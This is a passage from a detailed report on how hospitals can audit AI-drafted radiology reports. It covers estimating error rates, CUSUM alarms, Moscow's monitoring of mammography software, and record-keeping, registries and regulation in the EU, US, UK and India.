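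False alarms raise the estimate. If each auditor also listed five false errors that the other didn't, the formula would give 25 × 23 / 12, or about 48. The hospital should therefore use the formula only on adjudicated errors.

The number of errors that both auditors find also has to be reasonably large. If they had shared nine errors, the estimate would have been 40, and with 15 it would have been 24. At a true error rate of 2%, a hospital needs to read about 1,500 reports twice to have 30 errors. At six minutes per report, the second reading adds 150 hours, which the hospital can spread over a year. Reading the triggered sample twice would be quicker, but the result would apply only to the kinds of error that the trigger selects.

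Duplicate reads work best alongside seeded cases. If the sensitivity estimated from duplicate reads is 67% but auditors catch only 45% of seeded errors, both auditors are probably missing the same difficult findings, unless the seeded errors are harder to catch than real ones.

### Later clinical evidence

The third check uses what happens to the patient. A CT scan on the same day may show a pneumothorax that the software and the auditor both missed on an X-ray, and a biopsy may show whether a nodule was cancer. Of the three checks, only this one can expose a mistake that all the radiologists share.

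The main weakness of checking auditors against later tests is that only some patients have them. If an abnormality missed by the AI report is found because it soon makes the patient ill, it tends to be larger, and an auditor is more likely to have caught it. Sensitivity calculated from these cases will usually be too high.

Tests prompted by the audit can also make the auditors look more reliable than they are. If an auditor flags a possible nodule and the hospital orders a CT scan in response, the scan may confirm that the auditor was right. Nodules that auditors miss don't prompt a scan, so the auditors will appear to catch nearly everything. To avoid this, the hospital should record why doctors ordered each test and calculate sensitivity only from tests ordered for reasons other than the audit.

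Checking a random selection of passed reports is fairer but slow. In the opening example, four of the 955 reports the auditors passed were wrong, so the hospital would have to follow up about 240 passed reports to find one missed error. An automatic search for later CT scans, biopsies and cancer diagnoses would make this manageable.

A pneumothorax on a scan three days after the X-ray may have developed in the meantime, whereas a large tumour found a month later was almost certainly already there. The hospital should therefore set a time limit for each type of finding before it looks at the results.

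Even then, the abnormality may not have been visible on the original image. A radiologist who knows that a biopsy found cancer in the right lung can often point to a faint shadow there that few would have noticed beforehand. To judge whether the auditor should have caught it, the hospital can give the original image to new readers, mixed with similar normal images and without the biopsy result. If most of them also miss the cancer, the software's normal report was still wrong about the patient, but the case is weak evidence about the auditor's skill.

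## Acting on what the audit finds

Suppose an auditor re-reads a nine-day-old chest X-ray and sees a two-centimetre nodule. The AI draft said the lungs were clear, and a radiologist signed it. The patient's clinician has to hear about the nodule quickly, while a follow-up scan can still help. The developer needs the case soon, before the software makes the same mistake on many more patients. Feedback to the signing radiologist can wait until adjudication confirms the error.

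### Telling the patient's clinician

The auditor should alert the radiologist whom the hospital has authorised to correct reports. That radiologist looks at the image and checks whether a later scan shows that someone has already dealt with the nodule. If not, the radiologist phones the clinician. An addendum should follow, but it can't replace the call, because a clinician who has read a normal report has little reason to open it again.

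The hospital should call about a suspected error before adjudication, because a patient with a collapsed lung can't wait a week for the result. The error rate should include only confirmed errors, since it can be calculated a week later without harm. Calling early will cause some unnecessary calls, though the local radiologist's check should prevent most of them.

The deadline for acting should depend on the finding. A hospital might allow one hour for a pneumothorax or a misplaced feeding tube and two working days for a nodule. If the software released the report autonomously, someone may also have to call the patient, because the patient may have seen the "normal" result and decided to skip the next appointment.

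### Telling the signing radiologist

The signing radiologist should see the image, the draft and the signed report side by side, and have a chance to explain what happened. Perhaps the draft drew attention to the heart and away from the lungs, or the earlier scan failed to load. The hospital can fix problems like these, but it will only hear about them if radiologists don't expect to be punished for describing them.

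Chance is another reason to avoid blame. If 2% of signed reports contain a significant error, a radiologist with 50 audited reports has a 26% chance of having two or more errors through luck. The hospital will learn more by looking at all its radiologists together. If six of them signed drafts with the same false statement, retraining one won't solve the problem. Radiologists should also hear about the draft errors they caught, since this shows them where the software is weak.

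Radiologists may check less carefully as they get used to the software. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject the output of chest X-ray software in ten sessions over three months. The estimated chance of acceptance rose from about 70% to 83% at one trust and stayed level at the other. The team had no reference standard, so it couldn't tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it. A hospital that audits both drafts and signed reports can tell which happened, because it knows which accepted drafts were wrong.

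### Telling the developer

A developer can do little with a message that the software missed a nodule. It needs a case it can reproduce:

- the original image files, with the patient's identity removed
- everything else the software received, such as earlier scans and the reason for the examination
- the draft exactly as the software produced it
- the software version and its settings
- the auditors' finding and the evidence that confirmed it

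The developer then runs the same version on the same inputs. If the error appears again, the fault is probably in the model. If it doesn't, the software may have received the wrong earlier scan or only some of the images, a problem the hospital may have to fix. Some language models produce different wording from run to run, so the developer should run the case several times and treat an error as a fault even if it appears in only three runs out of ten.

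The hospital has to save these files before it knows which ones will matter. Luis and colleagues lost part of one trust's monitoring data because the platform kept it for only 30 days.

### Searching past reports for the same fault

An error found in an audit may be one of many, and most of the others will be in reports that nobody sampled. Software applies the same model to every image, so if it fails on one kind of image, it has probably failed on similar ones since the hospital installed that version. When a radiologist misses a nodule, by contrast, the cause may be tiredness or an interruption, and the next patient's report may be fine.

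Suppose an update on 1 March makes the software worse at spotting a pneumothorax on images from portable machines, and an auditor finds the first case on 20 April. The hospital has reported 4,000 portable X-rays in that time. If 1% of the patients had a pneumothorax and the new version missed half of them, 20 patients received a wrong report.

The hospital can find the others by running the previous version on the 4,000 images and having radiologists re-read any where the two versions disagree. The radiologists should also read a random sample of the rest, since both versions may have missed the same cases. If the fault is a false phrase, such as a comparison with a scan that doesn't exist, a text search may be enough.

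The search should start with patients who can still benefit. A pneumothorax from seven weeks ago has usually healed or come to a doctor's attention, whereas a missed nodule may still be a treatable cancer.

### Moscow's work with the developer of Celsus

The best-documented exchange between remote auditors and a developer is Moscow's work on Celsus, the mammography program whose scoring scale was described earlier. Celsus marked and classified findings but did not write full narrative reports, so the case is better evidence about the procedure than about the errors hospitals should expect in AI-generated text.

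*Methodology for testing and monitoring artificial intelligence-based software for medical diagnostics* (Vasiliev, Vlazimirsky and colleagues, 2023) divides the city's method into seven stages: self-testing, functional testing, calibration testing, technological monitoring, clinical monitoring, feedback, and refinement. The later stages repeat as long as the software is in use.

Functional testing of Celsus used only four mammograms. A radiologist found that the output lacked a "for research purposes only" label and that its coloured marks were hard to see on the black-and-white monitors used for mammography. The developer fixed both problems.

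Calibration testing measured accuracy on 100 mammograms, half of them abnormal. To pass, the software needed an AUC of at least 0.81, and no result could be more than 10% below the developer's claim. AUC measures how well a program ranks abnormal images above normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Celsus failed the first test, with an AUC of 0.73 and a sensitivity of 62%, compared with the 72% its developer claimed. The developer added training images and changed the model, and the new version narrowly passed a month later.

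| Test | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

Celsus then ran on live mammograms from 112 clinics between March 2021 and December 2022. Technological monitoring covered all of the roughly 600,000 studies and counted those where the software gave no result or analysed only some of the four standard images. If these defects exceeded 10% in a month, the centre advised the developer to investigate.

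For clinical monitoring, an expert radiologist reviewed 20 random studies a month in 2021 and sent the developer comments with screenshots. In 2022, the centre had more staff, so it raised the monthly sample to 80 and introduced numerical scores. The developer received a report every month. Radiologists in the clinics could also click "agree" or "disagree" beside each result. Of their 8,406 ratings, 79.2% were "agree", but rating was voluntary and all the ratings came from 33 radiologists.

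The developer released two more updates during this period. The update in month 9 added a standard breast imaging category to each result, at radiologists' request. The update in month 15 changed the model's architecture and added new types of finding. In January 2023, after a fifth calibration test, the city's compulsory health insurance began paying for readings by Celsus.

### How much did Celsus improve?

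Vasilev and colleagues report that average technical defects fell from 9.0% to 1.0% and the clinical score rose from 63.4 to 72.0. They credit these improvements to collaboration between the developer, testers and radiologists. Two of the paper's authors work for the developer.

The fall in technical defects is the more convincing result because it covers every study and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But defects spiked in months 12 and 19, and better software may not be the main cause of the overall fall. Many defects came from badly configured mammography machines, wrong settings chosen by technicians or faults in the image archive. The clinics may have fixed some of these themselves.

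The clinical score is much weaker evidence. Numerical scoring began in month 11, so the rise covers a year at most and cannot show the effect of the update in month 9. It could reflect only the update in month 15, which coincided with the change of expert and the dip in the score described earlier. Only one expert scored at a time. If both experts had scored the same 80 studies during a month of overlap, that would have helped to separate the new expert's strictness from the effect of the new version.

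The reported rise could also be due to chance, because a score based on 80 studies can have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, which is larger than the rise. If each figure summarises several months, the rise is more reliable, but the change of expert remains a problem.

The gain in accuracy between the first and last tests is hard to explain by chance, at least on those 100 mammograms. Smaller changes, such as the fall in sensitivity from 92% to 85% between versions 0.17.0 and 0.18.0, could easily be due to chance. The testers also chose the cut-off between "normal" and "abnormal" that worked best on the test images, which tends to inflate sensitivity and specificity.

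The study had no comparison group, such as clinics that kept an older version. The team also did not record how many cancers the clinics found or missed, so nobody knows whether women benefited. The best evidence for the method is the failed first test, which kept a version with 62% sensitivity out of the clinics.

A second Moscow product shows that updates don't always help. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (2026), describe seven calibration tests of software from Third Opinion. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.92 overall, but fell to 0.78 in the second test. In the sixth test, sensitivity was 81%, down from 90% in the fifth, and accuracy was 12% below the developer's claim, more than the 10% the city allows. Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the overall gains to the updates alone.

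The study also shows why a hospital should adjudicate a disagreement before sending it to the developer. Once the software was in routine use, an expert reviewed mammograms that the software and the radiologist had put in critically different categories. On average, the expert agreed with the radiologist in 50% of these cases and with the software in 32%.

### A running alarm

Moscow's monthly scores are hard to use as an alarm because each month is assessed separately. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart accumulates evidence from report to report, so it can detect a small but lasting rise that no single month would reveal.

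The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate and a rate it wants to detect, say 2% and 4%. Each audited report then changes a running score. The weights come from a standard formula, which *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* applies to surgeons' results:

Error: ln(0.04 / 0.02) = +0.693

Clean report: ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.021

An error raises the score a lot because it is twice as likely at a 4% error rate as at 2%. A clean report is almost equally likely at either rate, so it lowers the score only slightly, and it takes about 34 clean reports to cancel one error. The score never goes below zero, because otherwise a long good period could lower it enough to hide a later problem.

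One error raises the score from zero to 0.69. Twenty clean reports then lower it to 0.28, and another error raises it to 0.97. If the alarm limit is 3, five errors in 27 reports will trigger the alarm, and so will ten errors in 200.

The chart should include only the random sample, since triggered cases would set off the alarm by themselves. It should take reports in order of release and count only adjudicated errors. The two error rates it compares must also allow for the errors that auditors miss. If auditors catch 80% of errors, the chart should compare 1.6% with 3.2% instead of 2% with 4%.

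### Choosing the alarm limit

A low limit detects problems quickly but raises more false alarms. The approximate averages below are for the chart comparing 2% with 4%, starting from a score of zero:

| Alarm limit | Reports between false alarms, if the rate stays at 2% | Reports needed to detect a rate of 4% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 290 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 410 |

A hospital that audits 500 reports a month and sets the limit at 4 will have a false alarm about every 20 months and will detect a doubling in three to four weeks on average. A hospital that audits 80 reports a month will take about five months to detect it.

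Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, found the same trade-off when they applied the method to newborns in poor condition at a Bristol hospital. For first-time mothers, raising the limit from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average gap between false alarms from 1,730 deliveries to 4,420, but also increased the average time to detect a 50% rise from 710 deliveries to 1,300.

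The paper uses the lower limit, and its chart raised the first alarm at the 755th delivery of 2005. The paper treats the alarm as a sign of real deterioration, which is plausible because the rate for the whole year was above the baseline. But with that limit, the chance of a false alarm by the 755th delivery is roughly one in three, so a hospital should investigate an alarm before concluding that performance has fallen.

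A chart with a high limit can also miss changes altogether. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on 48 simulated shifts in the performance of models that predict patients' risk of disease. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the charts detected 38 of the shifts instead of 41, and the average delay in detection nearly doubled.

Running many charts multiplies the false alarms. Ten independent charts that each raise a false alarm every 20 months will together raise one every two months. Hospitals should therefore keep separate charts only for the few groups where they would act differently, such as autonomously released reports and signed reports.

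A chart can also track the software's output instead of its errors, which requires no auditors and can cover every image. Luis and colleagues did this for two commercial chest X-ray products, with one chart for each finding and direction of change. One product began reporting a widespread lung opacity more often than expected. But each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team didn't adjust for running so many. A change in output may also reflect a change in the patients. These charts can help auditors decide where to look, but they can't replace auditors, because software that has always missed the same nodules will never set off this kind of alarm.

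### Rules to set before the audit starts

The hospital should decide how it will respond to each alarm before one occurs. Once an alarm has occurred, the people who bought the software and the managers who depend on its speed will have reasons to wait for another month of data. Moscow's clinical monitoring of Celsus had no pass mark, so nobody was required to act on a low score. For the Third Opinion product, the city required a clinical score above 80% before routine use.

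These rules are an illustration for a hospital that audits 500 reports a month:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The score passes 2 | Checks the data and doubles the random sample for a month |
| The score passes 4, with most errors in one group | Returns that site, scanner or type of patient to radiologists |
| The score passes 4, with errors across several groups or no cause found within two weeks | Returns all reports to full human reading |
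| The corrected version fails its retest, or the score passes 4 again within six months | Withdraws the software |

If the software reproducibly makes an error that could kill a patient, the hospital should restrict its use the same day, whatever the chart shows. A fault that affects one report in 1,000 will hardly move a chart designed to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

The first step after an alarm is to check the data, because a new auditor or a recording mistake may have caused it. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend then sorting the possible causes into changes in the patients, in the images, and in the relationship between the images and the disease. If a busy winter has brought in sicker patients, the software may be no worse than before. But more patients are receiving wrong reports, so restricting its use may still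 be right.

A hospital can return to full human reading only if it has enough radiologists. In Sridharan and colleagues' study, radiologists working unaided took a median of two minutes per chest X-ray. At that rate, 10,000 X-rays a month would take 333 hours. A hospital that has let its reporting capacity shrink needs an agreement with a teleradiology company before the alarm goes off, or it will be tempted to ignore the rule.

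The vendor shouldn't decide whether an alarm counts. Feng and colleagues point out that a vendor monitoring its own product has a conflict of interest, though it can compare results from many hospitals and may recognise a fault sooner. They suggest that a hospital team of clinicians, statisticians and IT staff share the work with the vendor. The team needs the authority to switch the software off.

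The rules should also set conditions for the software to resume autonomous release. For example, the hospital might require a corrected version to pass a test on new cases and then produce 500 audited reports, with a radiologist reading every image.

### After a software update

In Moscow, a change to the model's architecture or main functions required a new calibration test, while a simple correction to the code did not. This rule saves work, but a small correction can have large effects, such as when it changes the order in which the software reads the images. A hospital can check for such effects with little effort by running both versions on a few hundred stored images. If the reports are the same, the correction needs no further test. If they differ, radiologists should read the cases where the difference matters.

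The hospital should restart the chart at zero when a new version goes live, because the old score describes software it no longer uses. It should be much more careful about changing the acceptable error rate. If each update raises the error rate by a quarter and the hospital accepts each new rate as its baseline, three updates will take the rate from 2% to 3.9%, perhaps without an alarm. The hospital can lower the baseline if a new version proves better, but it should raise it only by an explicit decision that it can justify to patients.

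If the vendor releases a version every month and the hospital audits 80 reports a month, the chart will usually restart before it can detect a doubling. The hospital can agree with the vendor on fewer updates, or keep a second chart that runs across all versions. The second chart can show that patients are getting worse reports, though not which version caused the problem.

### Keeping test cases out of the training data

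The errors an audit finds are valuable training examples, so a developer will want all of them. But once the developer has trained the software on those cases, the hospital can't use them to test whether it has improved. Suppose the hospital sends 40 confirmed errors, and the next version gets 38 of them right. The model may have learned to recognise the kind of nodule it used to miss, or it may have memorised those 40 images, and the hospital can only find out by testing it on new cases.

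Reusing a test set causes a milder form of the same problem even if the developer never trains on it. Moscow tested Celsus five times on the same 100 mammograms, and the developer knew the results when it planned its next changes. A developer who keeps the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the software to those images. The city has since published the set, so any company can now train on it.

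Results on a small, carefully chosen set of cases can also overstate how well a program performs in routine use. In *AI-Based CXR First Reading* (2023), Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues tested a commercial chest X-ray program in Moscow. Its AUC was 0.94 on 73 selected cases without technical defects and 0.84 on 4,752 routine ones. Part of the gap may come from the reference standard, which was a consensus of experts for the selected cases but a single radiologist's report for the routine ones.

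Withholding dangerous errors from the developer to protect a test set would be wrong because it could delay a correction. The hospital can send every confirmed error and test the next version on a random sample of patients examined after training ended. It can also keep a sealed set of older cases for quick checks before an update goes live, as long as none of the patients have images in the training data and the hospital regularly replaces some of the cases.

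Signed reports need care when used to train a model, because the model will learn any errors left over from the draft as if a radiologist had written them. To train or test the software, the hospital should use readings that radiologists made before they saw the draft.

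## Keeping audit records that regulators, hospitals and developers can use

A year after the auditor finds the missed two-centimetre nodule in the earlier example, the hospital may need that result to decide whether to renew the software, and a regulator may ask when the hospital first knew about the error. A spreadsheet entry that reads "missed nodule, serious" doesn't have enough detail for either purpose.

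### What to record for each case

This invented record covers the missed nodule. The last column gives the main decision that each field supports.

| Field | Entry | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 3.2.1, installed 2 March 2026 | Approving an update |
| Draft | "The lungs are clear. The heart is normal in size." | Buying the software, or allowing autonomous release |
| Signed report | The same two sentences, plus "No pleural effusion." | Continuing with the present checks |
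| Release route | Signed by a radiologist, 7 April | Restricting one route but not another |
| Selection | Random, 1 in 20 signed reports | Comparing sites |
| What the auditor saw | The X-ray, the reason for it (a cough) and an X-ray from 2023; images before text | Comparing sites |
| First score | 16 April: missed finding, nodule in the right upper lung | Retraining an auditor |
| Adjudicated score | 27 April: error in both texts; second auditor agreed, CT confirmed | Continuing or restricting use |
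| Harm grade | Clinically significant; no same-day action needed | Reporting an incident |
| Action taken | Clinician phoned and addendum issued 17 April; case sent to developer 28 April | Reporting an incident, approving the corrected version |

The software should write its own version number into the record. A vendor that hosts the product can install an update overnight, and a person filling in the form the next day may enter the old number.

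For a randomly selected case, the hospital needs to record the probability of selection as well as the word "random" in the selection field, because anyone who later combines this sample with another needs the probability to weight the cases. For a triggered case, the hospital should record what triggered the selection. Auditors should not see this field until they have submitted their score.

To make sense of a disagreement, a later reviewer needs to know what the auditor saw. If the 2023 X-ray had failed to load, the auditor could not have known whether the nodule was new. The hospital should also keep the auditor's original score after adjudication, because overwriting it would erase the record of how often adjudicators overrule each auditor.

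The most common mistake is likely to be keeping full records only for errors. The hospital needs the same fields for every report selected for audit, including correct reports and those nobody read. Without them, it can count errors but can't calculate an error rate for a particular version, site or release route.

### A summary that others can check

The invented summary below covers three months of chest X-rays and one software version. "Errors" means clinically significant errors that adjudication has confirmed.

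| Reports | Released | Audited | Flagged by first auditor | Errors | Error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autonomous release | 18,000 | 900 | 36 | 9 | 1.0% (0.5–1.9%) |
| Signed by a radiologist | 12,000 | 600 | 30 | 12 | 2.0% (1.1–3.5%) |
| All released reports | 30,000 | 1,500 | 66 | 21 | 1.4% (0.9–2.1%) |
| Drafts of the signed reports | – | 600 | 41 | 24 | 4.0% (2.7–5.9%) |
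| Triggered sample | – | 150 | 31 | 18 | No rate |

The hospital sampled both release routes at 1 in 20, so the overall rate needs no weighting. The intervals account only for random variation in the sample. If seeded cases suggest that the auditors catch 80% of errors, the best estimate of the overall rate is about 1.8%, and the hospital should print that figure beside the table.

The software releases reports autonomously only for X-rays it finds clearly normal, and the radiologists get the difficult ones. The lower error rate for autonomous reports in the first two rows is therefore not a reason to release everything autonomously. For the X-rays that go to radiologists, the relevant figure is the 4.0% error rate in the drafts, twice the rate in the reports the radiologists signed.

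The hospital should also publish how many selected cases the auditors never returned. Suppose it had selected 1,560 reports and the auditors had read 1,500. If all 60 unread reports contained an error, the rate in the sample would be 5.2% instead of 1.4%. It is very unlikely that all 60 did, but auditors tend to put off hard cases, so the true rate could well be somewhat higher than the one in the table.

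### Comparing two providers

A hospital that chooses between two products by comparing their published error rates can end up buying the worse one, as the invented figures below show.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate, outpatients | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Error rate, intensive care | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of audited reports from intensive care | 10% | 60% |
| Published error rate | 1.7% | 3.9% |
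| Expected rate at a hospital with 30% intensive care | 3.1% | 2.4% |

Provider B has a lower error rate in both groups of patients, but its published overall rate is more than twice the other provider's because most of its audited reports come from intensive care. If both providers publish separate counts for each group, the hospital can correct for this by weighting the groups' error rates by its own mix of patients, as in the last row.

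No such calculation can correct for different scales. The AI-generated reports in Sharma and colleagues' study had an error rate from 3.1% to 20.6%, depending on what counted as an error, so a vendor could honestly advertise either figure. Such a calculation also can't correct for a rate based on customers' complaints instead of a random sample.

Even if two providers used the same scale and sampling, one may have had stricter auditors. The fairest comparison is to run both products on the same images and have one group of auditors score all the reports in a single mixed queue, without knowing which product produced each one.

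### How radiologists monitor AI now

Few hospitals seem to keep records nearly this detailed. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten were not yet monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still in early trials. The products mainly detected abnormalities on mammograms, chest X-rays and CT scans, so the study is indirect evidence about software that drafts reports.

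The usual method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand, often as a trial before the product went live. Some departments let radiologists save wrong or interesting cases to a shared folder, or report them through a form opened with a QR code. One American radiologist used software to extract diagnoses from the reports, which made it possible to compare far more cases.

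Several participants distrusted "agree" and "disagree" buttons like the ones in Moscow's clinics. One pointed out that only some radiologists click them, and that they tend to click on the errors. The clicks can provide a useful list of faults, but an error rate calculated from them has no proper denominator.

The most common complaint was a lack of time. One radiologist did the work without pay or recognition of the time it took. Another said the vendor had neither suggested a way to monitor the product nor set up a way to give feedback. This radiologist also wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event", because without one people don't know what to report.

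Chow and colleagues recruited radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may monitor even less. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the 16, which may have made some of them more guarded about vendors. But a larger survey that the paper cites had similar results, with 58.4% of 185 respondents in 2022 not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. Practice may have improved since.

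### Registries and accreditation

A registry collects results from many hospitals. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists runs a voluntary registry of where hospitals use AI, but it held no performance data when Chow and colleagues wrote about it.

Hospitals can submit data to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry for measuring AI performance. They send the AI result, details of the scan and the patient, and the text of the radiologist's report. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model then extracts the findings from the report, and the registry calculates how often the AI agreed with them. Hospitals can compare their results with a national benchmark and with facilities of a similar type and region. The fee ranges from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and sites, plus $500 for a hospital new to the college's registries.

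The college calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist re-reads the images for the registry. This is a reasonable compromise for software that marks bleeds or blood clots, but it works badly for report drafting, because the signed report can keep the draft's errors. Suppose 20 drafts each miss a collapsed lung, and radiologists correct 12 and sign the other eight unchanged. A comparison of drafts with signed reports would record 12 disagreements and count the eight dangerous cases as agreement.

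The American College of Radiology did not include report drafting among the dozen uses it listed for its Assess-AI registry in 2026. If the college adds it, hospitals will need to submit the results of independent re-reads, along with the probability that each report was selected for re-reading. The registry already collects some of the data needed for a fair comparison. The college's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a national dashboard that breaks the data down by scanner, patients' age and sex, and how common each disease is.

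Since 2024, the college has also run ARCH-AI, a scheme that recognises hospitals for managing AI well. To qualify, a hospital needs a group responsible for AI, an inventory of its AI products and their versions, local tests before a product goes live, and continued monitoring with rules for when to stop using a product. In 2026 the college approved a practice parameter, or professional guideline, that covers the same topics. Neither appears to require radiologists to re-read a random sample, though a hospital could use an audit to meet the monitoring requirement.

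ARCH-AI currently offers hospitals recognition rather than accreditation. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reports that the college's council is expected to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027. Until then, an ARCH-AI certificate is evidence that a hospital has procedures for checking its software, but not that the software's reports are accurate.

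### European duties and their dates

Most of the European duties already in force fall on the manufacturer. The EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), has applied since May 2021 and requires manufacturers to follow a written plan for collecting evidence about their products after sale. If the evidence shows that a product needs correcting, the manufacturer must correct it and inform the authorities. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents, including those that might have led to death or serious harm.

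A missed nodule could therefore count as a serious incident even if the audit caught it in time. "Clinically significant" is broader than "serious incident", so the hospital should send the manufacturer every clinically significant error and record the date. If the manufacturer decides not to report an error that the hospital considers serious, the hospital can contact the national authority itself.

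The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which will almost certainly include certified report-drafting software. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Software already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of software intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed significantly. Public hospitals should take advice on whether this includes them. They will need a full version history to show when a design changed.

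Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a hospital that uses such a system is a "deployer" and will have to assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor it according to the manufacturer's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the software may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

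Six months is not long enough to keep audit records, because a cancer that the software missed may not be found for a year or more. The automatic logs also may not contain the AI's draft report. The hospital should keep the draft, the final report and the audit record for at least as long as it expects to use later scans and biopsies to check the reports.

The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Hospitals may supply that data, so audit records could become part of the provider's evidence. The provider can combine this work with its existing plan under device law. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. If the template included fields for denominators and selection methods, it would greatly improve the quality of the evidence.

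The AI Act gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement. For medical devices, however, the European Commission's text of *Article 73* limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights. If software missed far more cancers in one ethnic group, that might qualify as discrimination. An ordinary missed cancer would be reported under device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the Commission's draft guidance.

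The same draft guidance interprets a hospital's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as a duty to do so within 24 hours. It is unclear whether this period would start when the first auditor flags an error or when adjudication confirms it, which is one reason to record both dates. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A hospital can put a similar term covering all errors in its contract, so that the faulty version remains available for testing.

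More changes may follow, though none is law yet. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act, but according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the EU's governments and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them in. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate device law, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee also wants to exempt some product updates from a full reassessment and set rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

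### The United States, the UK and India

American device-reporting rules have covered hospitals as well as manufacturers since the 1990s. A hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a death has ten working days to report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. It has the same deadline for reporting a serious injury, but normally reports only to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. Drafting software used under a research protocol, as Mosaic's is, may fall under the rules for clinical studies instead.

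The FDA requires a new submission for any software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let a manufacturer seek advance approval for a plan that specifies what it will change and how it will test the result. A hospital should ask the vendor for this plan, because once it is approved, the vendor can make those changes to the model without a new FDA review. The hospital's audit may then be the only independent check of the new version on its patients.

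In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale and report serious incidents to the national regulator. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the regulator also published guidance in July 2026 on when products such as software that listens to consultations count as medical devices. That boundary matters less for software that interprets X-rays, which plainly has a medical purpose.

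India's device regulator treats medical AI as a device, but according to MedBound Times, the country has no enforced approval route equivalent to the FDA's or to European certification. Datta and 5C Network say an unsigned AI report has no legal standing in India, though this is not an official ruling.

The European provisions and the American and British device rules do not require a radiologist to re-read a sample of AI-generated reports. No known Indian rule does either. Article 26 comes closest, because it will require hospitals to monitor software according to the manufacturer's instructions. If a hospital persuades the manufacturer to include a random re-read in those instructions, the audit will become part of the hospital's legal duty from 2028.

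### Incentives to find fewer errors

One radiologist in Chow and colleagues' study said that vendors can't be left to "mark their own homework". Hiring an outside audit company may not solve the problem if the vendor pays, because a company that wants its contract renewed has a reason to recruit lenient auditors or grade doubtful errors as minor, even if nobody asks it to. If the hospital can't hold the contract, the contract should at least let the auditors publish their results without the vendor's consent.

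Two participants thought vendors should compensate hospitals for the work of checking their products, for example with a discount or paid research time. The work has value to the vendor, but a discount makes the product harder to abandon. A fixed payment for each completed audit, regardless of the result, would do less harm.

Financial penalties meant to make vendors careful can distort the error count. Suppose a vendor loses a month's fee if an audit of 500 reports finds more than ten errors. A vendor whose product has a true error rate of exactly 2% would lose the fee about 40% of the time by chance. Once the audit has found ten errors, the fee depends on whether the next doubtful shadow counts as another. The vendor will argue that the shadow is harmless, and the hospital will have a reason to insist that it isn't.

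Penalties are safer when tied to conduct that can be established without an auditor's judgement, such as changing the model without notice or failing to investigate a confirmed error by an agreed date. The hospital still needs its rules for restricting the software when errors rise. Within the hospital, a manager whose bonus depends on a low error rate is likewise a poor choice to run the audit.

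Unpublished audits create a further bias. If many hospitals each audited 500 reports from a product with a true error rate of 2%, and only those that found fewer than ten errors published, the published rates would average about 1.5%, even if every hospital reported its results accurately. Hospitals could prevent this by announcing each audit in a public register before it starts, with the sample size, the scoring scale and a date for the results.

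### Confidentiality and disclosure

In the United States, state laws generally keep peer-review records out of malpractice suits, though the details vary. Federal law gives similar protection to safety information that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations. A hospital that shares such records with a developer or a journal may lose the protection, so its lawyers may advise it to share nothing.

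There are good reasons for this protection. Radiologists are more likely to admit that they skimmed a draft if a patient's lawyer can't read the admission. At a small hospital, an error rate for signed reports may identify the one or two people who signed them. Raw discrepancies are also easy to misuse, since many turn out to be the auditor's mistake. The most serious worry is that hospitals would stop auditing if every result could be used against them.

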